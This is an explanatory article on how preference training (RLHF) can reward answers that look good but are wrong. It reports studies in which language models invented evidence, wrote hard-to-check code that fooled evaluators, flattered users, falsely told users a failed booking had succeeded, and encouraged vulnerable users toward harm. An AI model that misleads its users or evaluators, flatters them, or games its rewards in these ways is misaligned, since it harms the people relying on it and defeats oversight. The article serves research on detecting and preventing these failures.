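# Training AI models away from answers that look good but are poor on reflection

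## What are these outputs, and why does training on preferences produce them?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited for the success of the first ChatGPT. In RLHF, judges compare answers, developers train a second model to predict the judges' choices, and they then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Judges sometimes approve answers that they would reject after checking them, and training makes those answers more common.

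In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to serve customers in a simulated shop. A larger language model played the customers and judged the service. One customer would only buy a product with 8K resolution, a standard for very sharp screens. The chatbot replied that options A and C met the requirement, but neither did. The chatbot had the true product data in its input, but the customer couldn't see it. At the end of the chat, the reply would look like good service because it was clear, on topic and left the customer with a choice. The customer would discover the error only after buying the screen and unpacking it.

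Human approval is the verdict people give under ordinary limits of time, knowledge and attention. It can differ from quality on reflection, which is the verdict competent judges would reach with enough time, tools and knowledge of the consequences. Where a task has a right answer, quality on reflection means correctness.

### The training pipeline

A newly pretrained model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and got the right name, followed by a jumble about Florida's governor, an international convention on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. A fully trained model gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped. Lambert divides the training between these two stages into three kinds. Instruction tuning has the model imitate sample answers. Preference training moves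 it towards answers that judges like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style, along with "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". A wrong answer can win undeserved approval through its style.

The pipeline starts from a model that already follows instructions, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt $x$, developers sample several answers from this model and ask people to compare them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the classic description, covering OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors worked on that project, ranking four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

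Next comes the reward model. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the judges' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

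In words, the chance that a judge prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the score of the second. Equal scores mean 50%. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Developers choose the reward model's parameters so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

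where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge passed over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences carry information: add ten to every score and every prediction stays the same. So no point on the scale means "true" or "good enough". The comparisons also leave out the judge's reasons. Someone who picked an answer for its accuracy and someone who picked it for its neat headings leave the same record.

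The formula is still in everyday use. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses it to fit a 72-billion-parameter reward model and treats the score as a proxy for quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on a production chat system, uses Bradley–Terry scores to guide training, then adds a second reward model that compares two answers side by side to evaluate the result. The second model is meant to make it easier to notice when training has exploited the first one's errors.

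In the last step the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy ($\pi$), writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

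The first term is the training reward. The second is a penalty for drift, which grows as the policy gives an answer more probability than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Averaged over answers, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had such a term, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable for answers far from those examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT team added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while quality falls.

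The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Small differences in score can turn into large differences in behaviour. If two answers score 0.2 points apart, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that judges would prefer the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. Yet with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, full optimisation multiplies that answer's odds against the other by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If the 0.2 points came from an error in the reward model, the policy now repeats the error at scale. The penalty also doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. An invented specification is penalised no more than a real one if the starting model was equally likely to write both.

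### Three quantities and two gaps

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that people often conflate when discussing RLHF. The training reward is the score that training raises. Human approval is the judgment individual people give, usually in a hurry. Correctness is what the developers want, and establishing it often takes several experts with no time limit, which makes it too expensive to use for training at scale. In the shop example, the training reward is the number a reward model assigns to the chatbot's reply, approval is the customer's opinion when the chat ends, and correctness is whether the screen has 8K resolution.

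The first gap is between training reward and human approval, because the reward model can be wrong about what people approve of. It is trained on a finite set of noisy comparisons; InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The policy may also produce answers unlike any in the comparisons. The resulting failures are often so ridiculous that anyone who looks at the output rejects it. Wen and colleagues list some early examples from systems with simpler rewards, including a boat in a video game that circled endlessly to hit the same target and a summariser that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap while producing barely readable text.

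The second gap is between human approval and correctness. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Checking a few samples does not help much, because the developer who checks them can make the same mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' own experiments, preference training widened this gap.

Instructions to labellers can also create a gap between what a model is trained on and what its developers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The model was therefore trained on judgments made by somewhat different criteria from the ones the researchers cared about. The paper acknowledges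 this and leaves the harder design choices to later work.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. Both gaps allow it. The first is easier to exploit, because optimisation acts directly on the training reward and affects human approval only through it. But Wen and colleagues point out that the two gaps are connected. A reward model fitted to human verdicts inherits human weaknesses, so if rhetoric sways the raters, the reward model will score it highly, and a policy that learns to produce more of it will also persuade real people.

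A reward model that predicted every human verdict without error would therefore close the first gap but leave the second unchanged, so the main remedies address different gaps.

| Remedy | Gap it mainly addresses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better reward models | Training reward and approval | Scores track people's verdicts more closely, with fewer accidental bonuses for length or tone |
| Rubrics (written criteria, scored item by item) | Both | Named checks replace one overall impression; this helps with the second gap only if the criteria cover what hurried judges miss |
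| Critics (models that write down an answer's faults) | Approval and correctness | The judge reads about possible errors before deciding |
| Hindsight feedback (ratings after the consequences) | Approval and correctness | The judge sees what followed from the answer, in reality or in simulation |
| Adversarial training and testing | Both | Someone searches on purpose for bad answers that score well |

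All of these methods still rely on human judgment. Someone has to write the rubric, decide whether the critic's complaint is fair, and recognise when an answer found by adversarial search is bad, and they can get any of these wrong too.

### Why training favours polish

Some invented figures illustrate this pressure. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong answers in plain prose, and 70% of wrong answers with polish (a confident tone, tidy layout, a plausible citation). The model starts out right half the time, and its wrong answers are plain. Raters then approve 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of its answers. The developer can raise that rate in two ways.

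| Invented example | Correct | Approved | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| More accurate | 55% | 63% | 21% |
| Wrong answers polished | 50% | 80% | 44% |

Raising accuracy by five percentage points, which may take a great deal of training on hard problems, raises approval by three points. Polishing the wrong answers raises approval by twenty points without changing accuracy. To reach 80% approval through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 83% of the time.

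Polishing wrong answers also weakens the incentive to become more accurate. When wrong answers are plain, replacing one with a correct answer raises the chance of approval from 30% to 90%. When they are polished, the same improvement raises it only from 70% to 90%, so the reward for becoming more accurate falls to a third of what it was. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept as right, also rises from 30% to 70%, although they are the same people using the same standards.

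The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, and polished wrong answers scored well, so a model can learn to produce them without any intent to deceive. Even a model with no representation of the judge would come to produce them more often.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wen and colleagues apply it to human approval, which becomes a less accurate guide to quality when models are trained to get it. In the invented figures, the gap in approval between right and wrong answers shrinks from sixty points to twenty.

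The example favors polish by assuming that it takes no effort to add, while accuracy is hard to improve. Preference training can also raise accuracy, and where the model could already produce the right answer with a little more care, accuracy may be easier to improve than polish. Raters might also learn to distrust polish. Only experiments with real judges can show how often training improves polish instead of accuracy in practice.

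### Related faults

Several named faults fit this description fully or partly. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Overlong answers earn credit for their length even though the extra text adds nothing. Fabricated support is invented evidence, such as a made-up statistic, that makes a wrong answer look justified and discourages the reader from checking it. Formulaic prose, or "slop", has the form of an answer but gives the reader little information. Gaming automatic tests means writing code that passes a scoring program's checks but fails on other inputs. In this case, the judge is a program instead of a human.

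Slop is the loosest of these terms. The Oxford definition covers material from language models that people often view as low-quality or inaccurate, which is too vague to measure. So *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 people who work in language technology, writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields what they meant by it. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition. The researchers grouped the answers by whether the text gives useful information (density and relevance), whether that information is sound (factuality and bias), and whether the style works (structure, coherence and tone). They then hired professional copy-editors to mark faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. Across both kinds of text, irrelevance, thin content and the wrong tone best predicted that an editor would call the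 whole text slop. In the short answers alone, factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors.

By this account, slop overlaps only partly with answers that look good but fail on checking. Factual errors belong to both, but a practised reader can dislike padding and stock phrasing at first sight, so it is less obvious why preference training should encourage them. One plausible reason is that judges see only a few answers at a time. A stock opening or a bulleted list can win a single comparison, and the judge never sees how many other answers use it. The study does not test this explanation, since it measured readers' reactions and did not train any models. It does give a reason to doubt that models could replace human judges. Given the editors' own guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about 35%,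 and the models' agreement with the editors was close to chance.

### What "on reflection" settles

Some disagreements about quality come from haste or missing facts. Two customers may rate the 8K reply differently at the end of the chat, but they would agree once both had the product data. In cases like this, quality on reflection is well defined, even if it takes a lot of work to determine.

Other disagreements remain even once the facts are settled. Shaib and colleagues provide a small example. Their three main annotators, copy-editors with 15 to 30 years of experience, held three rounds of discussion to align their use of the categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 for factual errors but only 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. They highlighted largely the same passages as faulty, yet hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall. However,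 agreement was below 0.2 in every category on a stricter statistic, though the researchers consider that statistic misleading when annotators use the labels at different rates. The editors also gave their overall verdict before marking the faults, and might have changed it afterward.

When informed people still disagree, there is no single "verdict competent judges would reach", but training on a single score favours one answer without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and nobody changes their mind on reflection. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the short answer a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either, the optimal policy gives the short answer about 98% of the time. The answer preferred by 40% of raters almost disappears,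 even though the reward model represented the raters' preferences accurately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the broader point that errors in combining many people's preferences can look minor in the reward model and grow large once a policy is optimised against it.

Better checking cannot settle whose preference should win in such a case, or how to weigh helpfulness against caution. Developers make these choices about whom the model serves, whether or not they write them down. InstructGPT's labellers had not sent in the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what a stranger wanted. It makes sense to start measuring the second gap on tasks where such questions do not arise. Wen and colleagues chose reading-comprehension questions and programming problems because a computer can mark the answers.

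## Does preference training make models more convincing without making them better?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from experiments that Wen and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People approved more of the models' answers after preference training, though the answers were right about as often as before. A second team then found faults in the training code that make the result harder to interpret. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

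### The human study

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They reduced each question to two options, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

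Both policies had about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each first learned to imitate sample answers and then went through reinforcement learning, with one of these training rewards:

- a question-specific reward model, which the team fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions;
- an Arena reward model, which they fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply;
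- for programs, a point for passing the two easiest tests.

The programming reward was meant to approximate the judgment of a hurried human tester. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether the program passed the two easiest tests, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. The correlation between their verdicts and whether the program was actually correct was only 0.49.

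The team then paid people to judge the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they hired 10 students who knew Python, mostly from computing or electronics courses, and gave them ten minutes per question and the ability to run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an answer, never judged the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

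Correctness barely changed in any setup. Approval and the evaluators' mistakes both went up.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, question-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

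The false positive rates come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise reflects how the model presented its wrong answers rather than a change in which questions it failed.

The reading evaluators had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen, so they could search the passage but otherwise had to rely on the model's argument. Even before reinforcement learning, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a two-way choice. After training with the question-specific reward model, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. In that setup, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. Since correctness hardly changed, the evaluators must have rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

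Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a lack of effort could explain the effect. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% and 76% in the two reading setups, and 90% in programming), so a gullible few were not responsible. The programming result came from ten people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators also did not try less hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions whichever model had answered, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

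The team also trained the models with correctness itself as the reward and had evaluators judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". So the persuasiveness of wrong answers seems to depend on flaws in the reward, not on reinforcement learning alone.

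### How the wrong answers won approval

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its later inventions were more convincing. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Before training, the model defended a wrong option with a loose argument about publishers' revenue. After training, it defended the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage that included named economists and dollar figures. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

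The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors were usually subtle confusions of cause and effect. It also quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so looking up the quotations did not help evaluators who had no time to read the surrounding text.

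In programming, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators found it hard to follow, so they wrote three to five tests instead, and its wrong programs could pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

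Wen and colleagues tried to detect these programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The same kind of probe had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but on the new model it did little better than guessing. The probe may have failed because the model did not internally represent its programs as wrong.

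### Faults in the training code

In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared at ICLR 2026. They had meant to build on the original study and began by re-running its reading experiment with the Arena reward model. As in the original, training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the model answered B 88.5% of the time.

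Chandna and colleagues suspected that the cause was the code's truncation of each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened text still settled the question, and in about 86 to 88% of cases it did not. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the obvious way left to raise its reward was to argue better for the guess. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but none of the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

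A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A model that got every answerable question right and tossed a coin for the others would score about 12% + ½ × 88% = 56%. Accuracy had almost no room to rise, so the finding that it stayed flat is weak evidence about preference training in general. (The run that rewarded correctness directly did raise accuracy, so the model had some room.)

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. To fit it in, they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an option. Training now raised both reward and accuracy. Finally, they shortened the story again but kept the new model and prompts.

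| Run | Model | Story text | Prompts | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Original | About 50%, from about 52% |
| All changes | Llama 3.1 | Full for both | New | About 72%, from about 49% |
| Shortening restored | Llama 3.1 | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | New | Little better than chance |

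The last run counts against the re-examination's summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text. When the text was missing again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking did not return. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have made a difference. The team did not test them separately because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that the original finding looks fragile if either a change of model or more realistic prompts can remove it.

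The new prompts are a plausible explanation. They describe a checker that marks each quotation as found or not found in the story, and tell the reward model to distrust any quotation the checker has not verified. Invented quotations were one of the tactics that had fooled evaluators. A working checker would remove the reward for them even if the reward model had no access to the story.

Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition excludes a policy whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays at chance, although such a policy might be learning to persuade. Only human evaluators could determine whether it is, and the team did not repeat the human study.

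For the same reason, nobody knows how convincing the remaining errors were in the run with full stories. Suppose the false positive rate there had risen from 41% to 65%, as it did in the original study with the question-specific reward model. Evaluators would still have accepted slightly fewer wrong answers in total, about 21 per 100 answers before training (41% of 51 wrong answers) and about 18 after it (65% of 28). A model can therefore become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing, and the re-examination measured only accuracy.

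### The reply, and what still stands

The original team's reply appeared with the forum version of the re-examination. On intention, they pointed out that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded deception itself. They argued that using a reward a model can exploit is not the same as causing the exploitation on purpose. They called the study a "model organism", a simplified system for studying a failure, and said the flaws in the reward models were part of its design. On realism, they argued that shortening is common because many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model without the story resembles a person with no time to check a long article.

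The comparison with a hurried person fits the reward model, and the customer in the simulated shop, who couldn't see the product data, was in much the same position. But the shop's chatbot had the data and could have answered truthfully. In the reading experiment, the policy usually lacked the facts, as the reward model did, so training could hardly reward it for honesty.

The reply also fits poorly with the paper, where Wen and colleagues wrote of "standard, innocuous practices". A reader could not easily have noticed the problem, because the appendix that omits the passage from the question-specific reward model's inputs also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy did receive part of it.

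The re-examination gives no reason to doubt that human evaluators, with the passage available, accepted more wrong answers after training. The study still suggests that training for approval can make a model more persuasive when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine what is true, but it no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt that this study shows how often or how strongly that incentive affects models in a normal pipeline.

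The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code, but the re-examiners wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward is a bigger limitation. Wen and colleagues based it on two easy tests chosen to resemble the evaluators' own, so a program that passes them will tend to pass the evaluators' tests. The result is good evidence that learning to game a weak check also helps a model mislead people who use similar checks, but the experiment didn't use a reward model trained on preferences.

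Both teams used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, but these experiments cannot show whether its remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to spot. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies describing models' misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

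### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of it praising almost any idea uncritically and supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

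OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, is longer and gives details of the training and testing.

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can weaken the primary signal's influence even if nobody edits the primary signal, because the policy learns from the weighted total and the new signal takes up part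 of the weight.

Before release, the new version generally did well on offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend long sessions with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

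The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks would do well on it. The test measured human approval, which had gone up. The testers' unease was closer to a judgement of quality on reflection, but it wasn't expressed as a number that could be compared with the ratings.

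The case is limited evidence about causes. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, the update combined several changes, and neither account describes a training run that isolates the thumbs signal. OpenAI also did not report whether factual accuracy changed. The episode does show that a developer can release a model because users liked it in trials, then find it bad enough to withdraw.

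OpenAI then made sycophancy tests part of its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. In its earlier account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. That would help when users change their minds later, but some may stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

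### Why users' ratings are riskier than annotators' ratings

Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing, arrive continuously and reflect what customers want. But a user is judging advice about their own life, often wants a particular answer, and may rate the advice before it has had any effect. Paid annotators, by contrast, usually judge strangers' conversations and can follow written guidelines.

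Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point to a further difference. The model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. It does have information about a user, because the conversation itself reveals who is asking and what they hope to hear. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves reveal such clues too.)

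As a hypothetical example of what the extra information can do, suppose 2% of users want encouragement for a harmful plan. Of these users, 95% would approve of encouragement and 20% would approve of honest advice. Of the other users, 20% would approve of encouragement and 90% would approve of honest advice.

| Invented example | Approval across all users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 88.6% |
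| Encouragement for everyone | 21.5% |
| Encouragement for the 2%, honest advice for the rest | 90.1% |

A policy does best by giving everyone honest advice unless it can tell the groups apart. If it can, it gains 1.5 points overall by encouraging only the vulnerable users, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. The group's small size does little to protect them, because encouragement raises the chance of approval by 75 points in their conversations, and feedback from other users doesn't counter that incentive.

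Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel through a tool that failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often replied that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

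In a setting modelled on therapy, the team then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable, giving them background details that hinted at gullibility or dependence. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the background no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible. Feedback training also increased problematic behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

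The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so these results show how training responds to such ratings, but not how common they are among real people. In one setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, a harmful choice leads to a pleasant experience and then to higher ratings. They cited experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence from humans, reasoning that if annotators can be misled, users should be even easier to mislead. Carroll, one of the Williams paper's two lead authors, later co-wrote the re-examination that weakened that support.

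The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to flag.

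Standard tests missed much of this behaviour. Training on user feedback often left scores on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model's scores and the original's. Adding safety data even improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting. General benchmarks seldom contain the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour, so the researchers recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because only the developer has those conversations.

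## Can a reward model stop paying for length, polish and flattery?

Developers train a reward model to predict people's choices between answers, so any feature that helps predict those choices can affect the score. Length is one of the easiest to learn. *ODIN* (2024), a study from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the preferred one in 66% of the test pairs, and an ordinary reward model trained on the collection was right 70% of the time.

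That average combines two very different rates of agreement. The reward model agreed with people in 86.8% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 39.3% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than chance.

Some of this preference for length is reasonable, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, but level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. However, a policy in training can add length without adding information, and if the reward model was trained on comparisons with few padded answers, it has had little chance to learn that padding is worthless.

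Optimisation also enlarges the bias, as it does any small lead in score. If length were the only feature available and the split were 66–34 in favour of the longer answer, full optimisation with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the longer answer's odds against the shorter one by about 760.

### Measured biases for format and agreement

Counting features in the training data does not always reveal a bias in advance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on conversations with a helpful assistant, where about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. Yet for three of the five reward models they examined, roughly half of the policy's answers contained lists after reinforcement learning.

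According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound confident, which encourages a policy to replace hedged answers with confident ones regardless of how uncertain the matter is.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for agreement with the user on four sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured how often a model that had favoured the right answer switched when the user suggested a wrong one. The rates ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%. Size alone did not explain the differences, since three models with 8 billion parameters switched 25%, 51% and 76% of the time on school mathematics questions.

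Multiple-choice questions show whether a reward model switches answers, but users normally receive whole paragraphs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore took prompts containing a misconception and, for each one, sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models then scored all the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for a substantial share of prompts, across several benchmarks and types of reward model.

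### How quality falls while the reward rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of overoptimisation. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

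They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the policy, as described earlier.

To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} \ \text{ for best-of-}n$$

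With the starting model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial gain from optimisation and $\beta$ is the rate at which that gain declines. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the drift penalty.) Both coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data.

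The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. This example uses the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. It also assumes that the proxy score rises as $1.2d$, because the proxy scores in the experiment rose roughly linearly.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
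| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks when choosing from about 148 answers. Choosing from 60,000 raises the proxy score by more than 50%, but quality is about the same as when choosing from four. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop adding answers.

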